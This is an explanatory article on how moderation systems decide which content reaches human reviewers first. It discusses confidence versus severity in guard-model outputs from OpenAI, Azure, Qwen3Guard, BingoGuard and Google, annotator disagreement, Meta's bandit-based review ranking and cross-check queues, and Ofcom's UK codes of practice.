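The percentages show how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating. After fine-tuning on worked examples with cost ratios from 2 to 50, Qwen made the right choice almost every time, even on a type of decision it had not seen in training. When it was not given the accuracy, its score fell to about 84% because it made up accuracy figures.

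Language models can therefore learn to apply a cost ratio, but they still need a good estimate of their own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. Reasoning helped here and hurt at Zefr, perhaps because these models had the inputs to their calculation, while Zefr's had to estimate their own chance of error. Because the prompt supplied the cost ratio, the experiment doesn't show whether a model can judge how bad a particular mistake would be.

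### Why an item is hard to judge

A classifier can be equally uncertain about two items for different reasons, and the reason affects whether a moderator can help. Kivlichan and colleagues distinguish data uncertainty from model uncertainty, and only the second can be reduced with more training data. Data uncertainty can arise when people read a joke or interpret the guidelines differently. A new slang word that wasn't in the training data creates model uncertainty.

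Scores from ten separately trained copies of a classifier can separate model uncertainty from data uncertainty. In the example below, both comments have an average score p of 0.5 and the same total uncertainty, p(1 − p) = 0.25. The variance of the ten scores is the part due to the model, and the rest is data uncertainty.

| Comment | Scores from the ten copies | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
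|---|---|---|---|
| A disputed joke | All 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| An insult in new slang | Five at 0.05, five at 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |

A moderator who knows the slang can settle the second comment at once. If human raters split evenly on the first, a moderator will match the official label only about half the time, no better than the classifier. The Jigsaw study ranks both comments equally and assumes the moderator is right about both, so it probably overstates what a real team would gain from reviewing disputed content. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) instead treats disagreement among annotators as a separate signal.

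Zefr draws a more practical distinction between two "inconclusive" answers. A video of a burning car with no sound or caption might be news footage or a scene from a film, so the language model should answer that evidence is missing. If a video about alcohol-free beer is clear but the rule on alcohol doesn't mention such drinks, the model should answer that the definition is unclear. Bachar and colleagues propose sending the first kind of case to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the rules or retrain the model.

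That is more useful to a moderation team than a bare uncertainty score. One decision about alcohol-free beer can apply to hundreds of later videos, whereas reviewers who judge them one at a time may contradict each other. Even a senior reviewer needs more context to judge the burning car, so the escalation should, if possible, include the account's other posts or the original source. The language models chose these answers in fewer than 5% of cases, but leaving them out of the meta-model clearly raised the reported cost for two of the Gemini models.

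The two papers classify unclear rules differently, which can confuse readers who compare them. Bachar and colleagues call uncertainty from missing evidence "aleatoric", the usual term for data uncertainty, and uncertainty from unclear rules "epistemic", the usual term for model uncertainty. Kivlichan and colleagues instead count differing interpretations of the guidelines as data uncertainty.

Neither division measures harm. One video might show either a toy gun or a real one pointed at a classmate, and another might show either beer or apple juice. If the evidence needed to tell is missing from both, Zefr's system would label both "inconclusive evidence" and, if the other signals matched, give them the same place in the queue.

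## What a guard model's output means: confidence scores, severity levels and "controversial" labels

Zefr could use its language model's probabilities to investigate why a case was inconclusive. Most developers see only a ready-made guard's output, which may be a score from 0 to 1, a level from 0 to 7, or a word such as "controversial". These outputs measure different things, even though it is easy to rescale them all to one range and send the high values to reviewers.

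### OpenAI's scores measure confidence

OpenAI's moderation endpoint checks text and images for 13 categories of content. For each category, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1, which OpenAI defines as the model's confidence that the input contains that category of content. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The frame plainly depicts violence, though it may be harmless to show.

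Suppose one message scores 0.9 for harassment because it calls someone an idiot, and another scores 0.4 for threatening harassment because it may be a threat to kill. If the scores are calibrated and missing a threat is 100 times as bad as missing an insult, the expected harm is 0.9 for the insult and 40 for the threat. OpenAI suggests using the scores for human review queues, among other things, but a developer who sorts such a queue by the highest score will put the insult first.

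The category names contain some information about severity. For example, OpenAI separates threats from other harassment. A developer can give each category its own weight, but the model does worse on the more serious categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect model.

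| Broad category | Score | Narrower category | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening harassment | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening hate | 0.711 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 | Violent illicit advice | 0.725 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Self-harm instructions | 0.673 |
| Sexual | 0.950 | Sexual, involving minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic violence | 0.822 |

Precision is lower for rarer categories, so rarity may explain part of the gap. Developers still have to accept more false alarms to catch a given share of the threats in that test.

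A score of 0 can also mean that the model did not check the input for that category. Seven of the 13 categories, including threatening harassment, support only text, and an image sent without text automatically gets 0 for them. A photograph of a handwritten death threat, sent on its own, would therefore get 0 for threatening harassment. A separate field lists which input types each score is based on, and developers who don't read it may take an unchecked category's 0 as a confident "safe".

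*OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation for a guardrail library, describes OpenAI's moderation scores as calibrated. OpenAI's guide doesn't call them calibrated, and it warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibrating when the model changes.

### Azure's levels measure severity, without confidence

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a scale from 0 to 7. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the level indicates how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. By default the service merges neighbouring levels and returns only 0, 2, 4 or 6, which Microsoft's *Transparency Note* calls safe, low, medium and high.

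| Full level | Default output | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A review of toy water guns |
| 1 | 0 | General statements that could mean something else in context, such as how lions kill each other |
| 2 | 2 | Violence in fiction or real life, without much detail or any endorsement |
| 3 | 2 | The opinion that some people need a slap |
| 4 | 4 | Threats, violent fantasies and excuses for abuse |
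| 5 | 4 | Instructions for harming particular people or groups |
| 6 | 6 | Terrorist propaganda and calls for mass killing |
| 7 | 6 | A plan to bomb a hospital |

This scale does measure severity, but its default output loses some important distinctions. A violent fantasy and advice on how to shoot a stranger without getting caught both score 4, so a developer who blocks only "high" violence would allow both.

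The definition also limits what the scale can be used for. One of Microsoft's examples of level 2 self-harm content is a sentence about Oedipus stabbing his eyes, and one of its level 3 examples is a person who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. Both are scored 2 by default. That may be reasonable for a social network deciding what its audience should see, but a chatbot operator has to consider the danger to the writer, and the second message may most need a person's attention. OpenAI has a separate category for people who express an intention to harm themselves, but its score measures only confidence.

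Azure currently reports severity without confidence. Microsoft's *Text Operations*, the reference for the 2024 version of the interface, lists only a category and a severity level for each result. An earlier preview from December 2022, documented in Microsoft's *Content Moderator Client*, included both a confidence score and a risk level from 0 to 7 for each category.

Without the confidence score, a developer who receives a severity level of 4 can't tell whether the rating is nearly certain or could as easily have been 2 or 6. The developer therefore can't escalate items based on uncertainty or calculate expected harm, which requires likelihood as well as severity. Having people label a few hundred items at each level partly solves this. If half of the items rated 4 are harmless, 0.5 is a usable average likelihood for that level, though it doesn't show whether a particular item is harmful.

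Microsoft advises customers to adjust the severity threshold until the balance of false alarms and misses suits them. This is an awkward way to reduce false alarms. In Microsoft's own example of one, the service labels the sentence "you are a good person" as hate with a severity of 4. To let it through, a developer would have to raise the threshold to 6, which would also allow the racial insults and dehumanising claims that belong at levels 4 and 5. The developer wants to block content only when the classification is more certain, but the only available setting changes how severe content must be before the service blocks it.

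### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label measures disagreement

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". *HaloGuard 1.0* calls these labels "severity-aware", and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents them as three severity levels, but the report's definitions aren't based on how severe the harm is. Content is unsafe if it is generally considered harmful across most scenarios, and controversial if its harmfulness may depend on context or be subject to disagreement across applications. A petty insult that every platform bans is therefore unsafe, while a biology question that might help someone either pass an exam or commit mass murder is controversial, even though its potential harm is much greater.

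The way the Qwen team built the label confirms this. Human and synthetic data contained few controversial examples, so the team created the label from disagreements between models:

1. It divided the training data, more than a million examples in total, into two halves.
2. On each half it trained a strict model and a loose one, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
3. Each pair of models labelled the half it had not seen, and any item on which the strict and loose predictions conflicted became controversial.

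A larger model then helped clean up the labels. Nobody at any of these steps rated how much damage an item could do. The label marks disagreement regardless of which proportions produced which model, but the technical report is inconsistent about those proportions. It first says that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, then describes the strict model as the one trained with extra safe examples.

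Elkan's correction for training proportions helps show which items the two models disagree on. Take a guard trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. Doubling the safe examples halves the odds it gives to "unsafe", so it flags only items that the original guard would rate above 0.67. Doubling the unsafe examples lowers that threshold to 0.33. The two models therefore disagree on items the original guard would rate between 0.33 and 0.67, where it is least certain. The actual range will differ because the Qwen team tuned its proportions on a validation set and real models don't learn exact probabilities. Even so, the "controversial" label is much closer to a measure of difficulty than of severity.

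Suppose an operator reads the three labels as low, medium and high severity, and has reviewers check unsafe items before controversial ones. An obvious insult is labelled unsafe, with a likelihood of 0.97 and a severity of 1. A question about growing a bacterium is labelled controversial because it could come from a student or a poisoner, with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 1,000. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected harm of about 1 for the insult and 400 for the question, but reviewers see the insult first. A disputed joke about a nationality, with an expected harm of about 0.5, would also be labelled controversial and get the same priority as the question.

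Qwen3Guard's two modes don't separate the joke from the question either. The strict mode treats all controversial content as unsafe and refuses both, while the loose mode treats it as safe and allows both. The guard also names a category of harm for unsafe content, so an operator could be strict about violence and loose about milder subjects. But some categories are too broad for this, such as "Unethical Acts", which includes both insults and threats.

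The label is useful for adapting one guard to different policies, as intended. In tests of the 4-billion-parameter version, adding it raised F1 on ToxicChat from 71.1 to 80.9 in loose mode, and on Aegis, a benchmark with a stricter policy, from 86.1 to 90.9 in strict mode. In the wrong mode, F1 was lower than without the label, at 66.2 on ToxicChat and 75.3 on Aegis. Operators who know how permissive their policy is can gain a lot from the label, as long as they don't also use it to decide what is most urgent.

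### BingoGuard learns severity from written rules

BingoGuard, by contrast, rates how harmful an answer is. Yin and colleagues wrote rules for 11 topics, including weapons, self-harm and privacy, that rate answers from level 0 (safe) to level 4 (most harmful). The levels depend on seven considerations, including whether an answer discusses, explains or encourages something harmful, whether it threatens one person or a group, and how graphic it is. For privacy invasion, a discussion of the subject is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions level 3, and instructions that someone could act on immediately level 4.

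Examples at a chosen severity level are hard to collect because most chatbots refuse harmful requests. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer them, had other models rewrite each answer at all four levels, and asked people to select the rewrites that matched the rules. This left between 273 and 502 answers per level. They used some of these to train a separate generator for each level, and the generators wrote the answers for the training set. Each training answer's severity label is therefore the level its generator was trained to produce. People checked every label in the test set.

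BingoGuard's average F1 across the severity levels was 78.4, compared with 54.3 for GPT-4o with five worked examples. A version trained only to grade severity reached 69.3, so learning to tell safe from unsafe helped with grading. But removing the severity task changed the 8-billion-parameter model's scores for detecting harmful answers by less than half a point, so severity grades added information without noticeably affecting detection.

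BingoGuard detected few of the mildest answers (level 1), partly because Yin and colleagues left level 1 examples out of the data they used to train it to classify answers as safe or unsafe. They had found that including those examples hurt performance on other benchmarks.

#### Does the probability of "unsafe" rise with severity?

Yin and colleagues also tested whether a guard's probability of "unsafe" could serve as a severity grade. For Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard, the average probability on harmful answers was above 0.9 at every severity level. Llama Guard 3 missed most of the level 1 answers, so these averages can't include the answers it passed. They suggest that a guard's probability is a poor measure of severity within the content it flags. For Llama Guard 3 and another guard, MD-Judge, the average did not rise consistently with severity level.

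The test set included 279 questions with more than one answer. Ranking the answers by probability gave a different order from ranking them by severity for 56 questions (20%) with Llama Guard 3, 70 (25%) with MD-Judge and 80 (29%) with BingoGuard. A random order would be wrong for at least half the questions, so probability was usually a fairly good guide to the relative severity of answers to the same question. But an operator has to compare different kinds of harm, such as a privacy violation and a weapon recipe, and can't tell which is more severe from a probability of 0.95 for both.

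Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard to give a severity score from 0 to 100. A language model assigned the training scores using a rubric that divides the scale into five 20-point tiers. An operator with a strict policy blocks content that scores 20 or higher, and one with a loose policy blocks content that scores 60 or higher. With tuned thresholds, FlexGuard's F1 on prompts averaged 81.8 across the three policies, against 75.1 for Qwen3Guard. The same kind of model trained only on safe-or-unsafe labels scored 64.3, so most of the benefit came from learning severity rather than from the underlying model.

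### An output with both axes

A guard's output would be more useful for escalation if it reported likelihood and severity in separate fields and gave a reason for any doubt. The following outputs for three familiar messages are invented.

| | Disputed joke | Bacterium question | Death threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Hate | Biological weapons | Threat |
| Likelihood | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| Severity if harmful | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
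| Reason for doubt | People read it differently | The user's purpose is unknown | None |
| Sensible response | Clarify the rule | Send to an expert with the rest of the conversation | Block and check on the person named |

Severity should measure how bad the content would be if harmful, but rubrics often include some doubt about whether it is harmful at all. Ding and colleagues' tiers depend partly on how clear the user's intent is, BingoGuard's considerations include whether an answer is harmful only in some contexts, and Azure's level 1 is for text whose meaning may change with context. A dangerous question with an unclear purpose can therefore get a low grade. An operator who then multiplies that grade by a low likelihood of harm counts the same doubt twice. If a rubric reduced the severity of the medicine questions from 1,000 to 50 because most people who ask are innocent, their expected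 harm would fall from 20 to 1.

An Azure severity level of 6 is worse than a 2, but not meaningfully three times as bad. The operator therefore also has to decide how much weight to give each level, much as Meta gives different harms different weights when it ranks posts for review.

Google already offers most of this in its filters for Gemini. Its *Safety and content filters* guide describes a probability score and a severity score, each from 0.0 to 1.0, and notes that content can be low on one and high on the other. Sample output in the documentation of LangChain, a software library for building AI applications, lists both scores for every category, so developers can combine them as they like. Developers can also have Google block content, based either on probability alone or on both scores. The guide lists the combined method as the default, but *SafetySetting*, an older Google reference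 page, lists probability alone, so developers should set the method explicitly.

Rounding is a bigger problem for severe harms. Google rounds both scores to one decimal place, so the medicine questions' likelihood of 0.02 becomes 0.0. Their expected harm is then zero at any severity, so they would drop out of an expected-harm queue.

### When people disagree about severity

All of this assumes that people can agree on how severe something is, and often they can't. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied Instagram comments that five paid annotators had rated as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. All five chose the same grade for only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments that a majority considered cyberbullying and that had a single most common grade. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.19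 for the three grades of cyberbullying. The annotators worked from written guidelines with examples, so vague instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Annotators agreed more often on severe comments, where agreement matters most. At least four of the five agreed on 45% of the comments whose most common grade was severe, compared with 22% of those whose most common grade was mild, by the counts in the paper. BingoGuard's annotators agreed more than these did, with an alpha of 0.67 on 200 answers. They had detailed rules for each topic, but their task was also easier because models had written the answers to fit particular severity levels.

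People can also agree on how harms rank without agreeing on the grades. In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, the four annotators' median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern between people and their language model. The model's labels matched human ones for only 70% of prompts and 63% of answers, but its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the human severity tiers for both. Agreement on order is often enough for an expected-harm queue, which can tolerate rough severity estimates.

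When annotators still disagree, a guard can report the disagreement instead of giving a single label. Suppose three annotators rate a comment moderate and two rate it severe, and the operator assigns these grades values of 10 and 1,000. The majority label gives a severity of 10, while the average of all five ratings is 406. One mistaken "severe" rating among five would raise the average by about 200, so an operator should get more ratings before relying on a single severe one. Bisharat and colleagues found that developers can come close to predicting such distributions by adjusting an existing model's probabilities after training.

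An average still doesn't settle whose judgment should count. OpenAI's paper on its original moderation system, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), warns that majority votes may override minority opinions. The *DisaBench* annotators gave their highest ratings to harms close to their own experience of disability, and most other raters might have graded those harms as mild. When Bisharat and colleagues tested distributions on an irony dataset, the predictions matched both men's and women's judgments better than majority labels did, but the gap between the two groups stayed the same. If the targets of a threat consider it more serious than everyone else does, the operator has to decide how much weight to give their judgment.

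## Which posts people review first: Meta's ranking and Ofcom's code

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had to turn such judgments into numbers because its reviewers can check very little of what people post. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 15,000 reviewers checked more than 2 million items a day in December 2021. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites a figure of 60 billion Facebook posts a month in 2023. If both figures held at once, reviewers would check roughly one post in a thousand.

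### From order of arrival to three factors

In Facebook's early years, reviewers handled users' reports of posts in the order they arrived. If 1,000 reports are waiting and reviewers clear 100 an hour, a death threat at the back of the queue waits ten hours behind spam and petty quarrels. Meta has since acknowledged that reviewers often spent too much time on mild or clearly harmless posts.

In 2020, Meta changed the order of review so that software would rank posts by severity, virality and likelihood of violation, as King and Gotimer explained in *How We Review Content*. The ranking covers both posts that users report and posts that Meta's systems detect. Those systems may remove a post without a reviewer if they are nearly certain that it breaks the rules, though since 2025 Meta has changed how much confidence this requires. Confidence therefore helps determine which posts reach reviewers,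 who see them in the order set by the three factors.

King and Gotimer also warned that reviewers would be less likely to look at reports about mild content that few people see. Someone who reports such a post may get only an automated decision.

Meta defines virality as how quickly people are sharing a post. Its definition of severity is less clear. The definition, "How likely is it that the content could lead to harm", covers the probability of harm, not how bad the harm would be. Avadhanula and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, give a more precise version.

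### Integrity value

Their measure of what Meta gains by taking down a violating post is called integrity value:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Meta assigns a severity number to each type of violation. The view forecast is based on how similar posts by similar users have spread. It uses a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as when one share leads to others.

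The constant stops severe posts with small audiences from dropping to the bottom of the ranking. Suppose a celebrity's insult will get 50,000 more views and a death threat in a small group will get 20. The severities and constants in this example are invented.

| | Insult | Death threat |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted future views | 50,000 | 20 |
| Severity | 1 | 500 |
| Integrity value with no constant | 50,000 | 10,000 |
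| Integrity value with a constant of 200 | 50,200 | 110,000 |

Without the constant, reviewers would see the insult first. Any constant above about 80 puts the threat first, which makes sense because a threat can harm its target even if nobody else reads it. But a very large constant would make audience size almost irrelevant. With a constant of 1 million, a death threat with 100,000 predicted views would score only 10% higher than one with 20.

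### One severity estimate from many risk models

Meta knows a post's true severity only after a reviewer has checked it, so it has to predict severity to rank posts for review. The prediction is based on scores from many risk models. Some are machine-learning classifiers for a single kind of violation, and others are simple rules that match particular phrases. Their scores aren't comparable, because 0.8 from a nudity model and 0.8 from a hate-speech model may mean very different things.

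Avadhanula and colleagues solve this by learning a multiplier for each range of each model's scores. Suppose five posts scored 0.8 on a hate-speech model, and reviewers found two violations with a severity of 10 and three harmless posts. The harmless posts count as 0, so the average severity is 4. The multiplier for that range is

sum of (score × severity) / sum of (score²) = 16 / 3.2 = 5

The next post to score 0.8 therefore gets a predicted severity of 0.8 × 5 = 4. This prediction already includes likelihood, because 4 is a 40% chance of a violation multiplied by a severity of 10. Multiplying the prediction by the post's audience size gives an estimate of expected harm.

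If several models score the same post, the system uses the highest of the rescaled predictions. Engineers can then see which model put a post in the queue, which helps when one type of violation suddenly increases. The drawback is that two moderate scores move a post no higher in the queue than the larger one would alone.

This ranking leaves out the harm a false alarm would do. That is reasonable for this queue because its posts stay up until someone reviews them, as on the sites where only moderators can remove comments.

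### Uncertainty as a reason to explore

A ranking that learns only from reviewed posts can keep repeating a mistake. If the system underrates a new risk model, reviewers never see the posts that model flags, and nobody finds out that the model was right. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine whose payout a player can learn only by playing it.

Meta's answer was to add a bonus to each multiplier. The bonus is

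σ × √(ln(1/δ) / sum of score²)

where σ measures how widely the true severities scatter around the predictions, and δ sets how cautious the estimate is. Each reviewed post adds to the sum of squared scores, so the bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. With δ at 0.1, the hate-speech example gives the following results, if the 500 posts have the same mix of outcomes as the five.

| Reviewed posts that scored 0.8 | Predicted severity | Added by the bonus | Severity used for ranking |
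|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 |

After 500 reviews, a post that scores 0.8 still has a 40% chance of being a violation. A queue sorted by uncertainty would put it near the top. Meta's ranking gives it almost no bonus, because earlier reviews have already shown how often posts with that score from this risk model are violations. The bonus goes to posts whose review would improve the system's estimate of how a risk model's scores relate to violations, and severity is estimated separately.

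The method proved useful after the 2021 European football championship final, when people abused Black players with emojis that were harmless in other contexts. Meta's engineers quickly wrote a risk model that flagged posts combining those emojis with talk of football. The bonus gets reviewers to check what a new model like this flags, and their decisions soon show how reliable it is. When the abuse dies down, the multiplier falls again. The system updates its multipliers every five minutes and gives older reviews less weight, because people who post banned content keep changing how they do it.

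### Ranking by how fast harm is accumulating

Posts that aren't reviewed at once wait in a pool, and each time a reviewer becomes free, the system picks one. Avadhanula and colleagues rank posts by how fast their integrity value is changing rather than by the value itself.

Suppose two posts are equally severe. One will get 10,000 views in the next hour and then fade, while the other will get 20,000 spread evenly over 20 days, or about 42 an hour. The slower post has twice the integrity value. But if only one can be reviewed now and the other must wait an hour, reviewing the slower post first allows 10,000 views of the faster one, while reviewing the faster post first allows about 42 views of the slower one.

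A constant has no rate of change, so a ranking based strictly on rates would ignore the constant that protects severe posts with few views, such as the death threat in the small group. The paper's main text doesn't explain how the working system handles this.

### The test in August 2021

Meta compared the bandit with its existing system from August 9 to August 20, 2021. The existing system, Whole Post Integrity Embeddings, used a single model to rank all types of violation. It had replaced a system that gave each type a fixed share of the reviewers. Reviewers handled about 1.18 million items under the existing system and 0.96 million under the bandit.

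With the same number of reviewers, the bandit produced 13% more integrity value. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the bandit. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is 390 full-time reviewers, less than 3% of the workforce. This estimate probably covers only part of Meta's reviewing, because so few extra people, working on lower-ranked posts, would be unlikely to add 13%.

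The 13% rise is also measured in integrity value, which the bandit was built to increase. Integrity value combines views and severity, so the rise could come from catching a few more terrorist posts or many more widely viewed insults, and the published result doesn't separate the two.

Meta dropped Dari, Pashto and Urdu partway through because of "world events", presumably the Taliban's capture of Kabul, which happened during the test. The 13% therefore leaves out the places where violations were probably changing fastest and mistakes could have mattered most.

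### When reviewers can't keep up

Every review delays the posts behind it, especially at busy times. The earlier escalation rule treats the cost of a review, r, as fixed. Lykouris and Weng replace r with the length of the queue.

In their model, a classifier first keeps or removes each post. The expected loss per hour from leaving that decision alone is the same minimum as in the escalation rule. Multiplying it by the number of hours for which people will go on seeing the post gives the total loss that a prompt review could prevent. The system sends the post to reviewers only if

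weight × hourly loss × hours ≥ number of similar posts already waiting

Suppose a service has two types of post, disputed insults and possible threats, each visible for 24 hours. The paper's formula sets the weight at 1/√48, or about 0.14. If an insult has an hourly loss of 0.5, the left side is 1.7, so the system adds another insult only when no more than one is waiting. If a possible threat has an hourly loss of 5, the left side is 17, so the system keeps adding threats until 18 are waiting. On a busy day, the classifier's decision on most insults therefore stands, while threats still go to a reviewer.

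When a reviewer is free, they take the oldest post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review each type. Severe posts tend to go first because the system lets their queue grow longer.

Lykouris and Weng proved that sending every post to human reviewers can be as bad, in order of magnitude, as sending none. If one post arrives every hour and a reviewer finishes one every two hours on average, the queue grows until posts have lost their audience before anyone reviews them. Fixed thresholds can do just as badly when the mix of posts changes. The avoidable loss then grows in proportion to how long posts stay in view, so it quadruples if they stay four times as long, while under the queue-based rule it only doubles.

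#### Videos that nobody reviews

An exploration bonus can also fail when reviewers are overloaded. Lykouris and Weng construct a case with two types of post. Half the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the videos stay in view for only 1/96 as long. The system has data on the text posts but none on the videos.

Even with the largest plausible bonus, a video seems less worth reviewing than a text post, because people will soon stop seeing it. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never watch a video. Without data from reviews, the classifier still estimates the harm in a video at zero and leaves every video up.

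The bonus makes a post look more harmful than the evidence suggests, but it doesn't account for what a review would teach the classifier about later posts. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a separate queue that holds one post at a time, which reviewers always handle first. A post enters it only if the data can't yet show whether posts of its type are harmful on average. They describe Meta's bandit as relying on a similar bonus alone, but Meta's system may not have failed in this way, because it learns about risk models that each score many kinds of post. Lykouris and Weng's model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

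### What the ranking can't reach

A post enters Meta's ranking only if a risk model flags it or a user reports it, and Meta's automatic systems did not flag the livestream of the 2019 Christchurch attack. The exploration bonus does not help when the risk model confidently gives a harmful post a low score, because the system multiplies the bonus by that score. The predicted severity is also close to zero if every score is close to zero.

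A score that is too low but not zero can also cancel the effect of the constant. If the risk models estimate only a 2% chance that the death threat is real, its predicted severity drops from 500 to 10. Its integrity value, with the constant of 200, drops from 110,000 to 2,200, far below the insult's 50,200.

Meta sets the severity numbers as a matter of policy, and Avadhanula and colleagues don't publish them. Each type of violation has one number, so a vague threat and a detailed plan get the same severity if Meta classes them as the same type. A post that the rules allow has a severity of zero, however much harm it does. The numbers are still easier to examine than a queue sorted by uncertainty, because an auditor can ask why one type is weighted ten times as heavily as another.

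### The other queue: posts that Meta may have removed wrongly

Integrity value covers harmful posts that are still up. For a post that Meta removes, the expected loss comes from a possible false alarm and equals (1 − p)F. Meta handles these cases with separate systems.

The oldest, cross-check, began in 2013 and gives some posts an extra review before Meta acts on them. From 2020 it ranked most of its queue by "false-positive risk", according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. That risk generally depended on three factors:

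- the sensitivity of the account or page
- the severity of the alleged violation
- the severity of the penalty

Despite its name, the framework mainly measured how bad a mistake would be, because none of the three factors was the chance that Meta had made one. A famous politician's obvious violation could rank above a doubtful removal of a small newspaper's post. A newer ranking adds the probability of a false positive and the predicted reach, which brings it closer to measuring expected harm.

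Meta considers its own losses as well as users' when it decides who gets extra review under cross-check. In October 2021, its lists guaranteed some form of extra review to about 660,000 accounts and other entities. These included human rights defenders and journalists, but also high-value advertisers, whom Meta listed "to protect revenue".

Meta also varies the number of reviewers. Its Dynamic Multi Review system sends a case to more people and takes a majority vote. The number of votes depends on factors such as views and potential harm. Using severity this way makes sense when reviewers are fallible, as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

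#### A news report that nobody rechecked

In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in India reported on Facebook that the Taliban had promised to reopen schools and colleges for women and girls. Two human reviewers judged the post to be a violation, and Meta removed it as praise of a terrorist organization, although its rules allow news reporting about such groups. Meta also penalized the page's administrator, who lost access to features such as live video.

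The post then entered a queue called High-Impact False Positive Override (HIPO), which Meta uses to find wrongful removals. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, found that Meta ranks posts in this queue by factors including the sensitivity of the topic, the probability of a false positive, the predicted reach and the identity of the poster. Reviewers work through the queue only as far as capacity allows, and they never reached this post. In mid-2022 fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers were assigned to the queue, and they also had to cover others.

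Meta restored the post only after the Oversight Board had picked the case. By then the announcement was no longer news, and the post had only about 300 views. The Board concluded that a news outlet's report on a matter of public interest should have scored highly enough for a review.

Two features of the ranking may have lowered the priority of the newspaper's post. A small audience reduces a post's predicted reach, although the administrator's penalty was as heavy as it would have been for a popular post. Meta considers the severity of the penalty in cross-check but did not name it as a factor in HIPO. The two reviewers' agreement may also have made a mistake look unlikely, but both could easily make the same error because Meta told reviewers to remove a post when the user's intention was unclear. The Oversight Board asked Meta to consider making the ranking more sensitive to news reporting,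 where wrongful removals seemed common, and to add review capacity across languages.

A better formula would have ranked this post higher and another lower. But with so few Urdu reviewers, some wrongful removals would still have gone uncorrected, so the number of reviewers for each language affects the outcome as much as the weights do.

### What Ofcom asks of other platforms

British rules now recommend a similar ranking. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023. One measure in Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) covers services that are large or that run a significant risk of several kinds of illegal harm. They should have a policy on which content to review first, and it should take account of at least three things:

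- how to keep down the number of UK users who encounter an item of illegal content
- how severe the harm could be, including harm to children
- how likely the content is to be illegal, including whether a trusted flagger, such as an expert organization, has reported it

The code's factors correspond closely to Meta's virality, severity and likelihood. The code does not list a classifier's uncertainty, so a platform that sorted its queue by uncertainty alone would not be following the measure. But the code gives no formula or weights, so two platforms could rank the same posts in opposite orders and both follow it.

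The measure is not compulsory either. The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments to the illegal content codes of practice* confirms that platforms may use other methods if they can show that these meet the same legal duties. A platform that follows all the relevant measures counts as having met those duties, while one that uses other methods must record what it did and why. The first codes took effect in March 2025.

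#### Where the code puts doubtful cases first

Ofcom recommends almost the reverse order for known child sexual abuse material. Platforms use hash matching to compare images with digital fingerprints of this material. Ofcom recommends that the people reviewing the matches prioritise those most likely to be false positives.

The escalation rule explains the difference. All the matches concern the same very severe kind of content, so severity does little to distinguish them, and the platform is supposed to take matches down swiftly anyway. Review is then mainly useful for correcting false alarms, so it helps most where they are most likely. A false alarm can be serious because it may lead to an innocent person being reported to the National Crime Agency.

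For intimate images shared without consent, Ofcom's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice for user-to-user services* list two separate factors that a platform's review policy should consider. One is how severe the harm could be to the people shown or to viewers (M), and the other is how a wrong decision would affect the user who posted the image (F).

#### Changes in 2026

Ofcom revised the codes several times in 2026. The wording above comes from a consolidated draft of June 25, which was not in force when Ofcom published it. One set of amendments requires platforms' criteria for prioritizing content to cover self-harm and cyberflashing (sending unwanted sexual images). Computer Weekly expected the amendments to take effect in the autumn. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) added a measure for crises, when illegal content may suddenly increase and a queue that normally works can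 overflow.

The latest revision went to Parliament on November 16. It amends four codes and adds a fifth, on technology that proactively detects illegal content. According to Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Parliament has 40 days to object, and the changes take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the codes. Murray's summary mentions no change to the three factors.

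Under Ofcom's code, platforms would keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommendation feeds until they have assessed it. Ofcom had proposed in 2025 that platforms should not recommend such material to any users before a review. Holding a post back slows the growth of its audience while it waits, so a mistake in the ranking does less damage. But harmless posts also lose part of their audience during the wait, which could be long on a platform with too few reviewers in some language.

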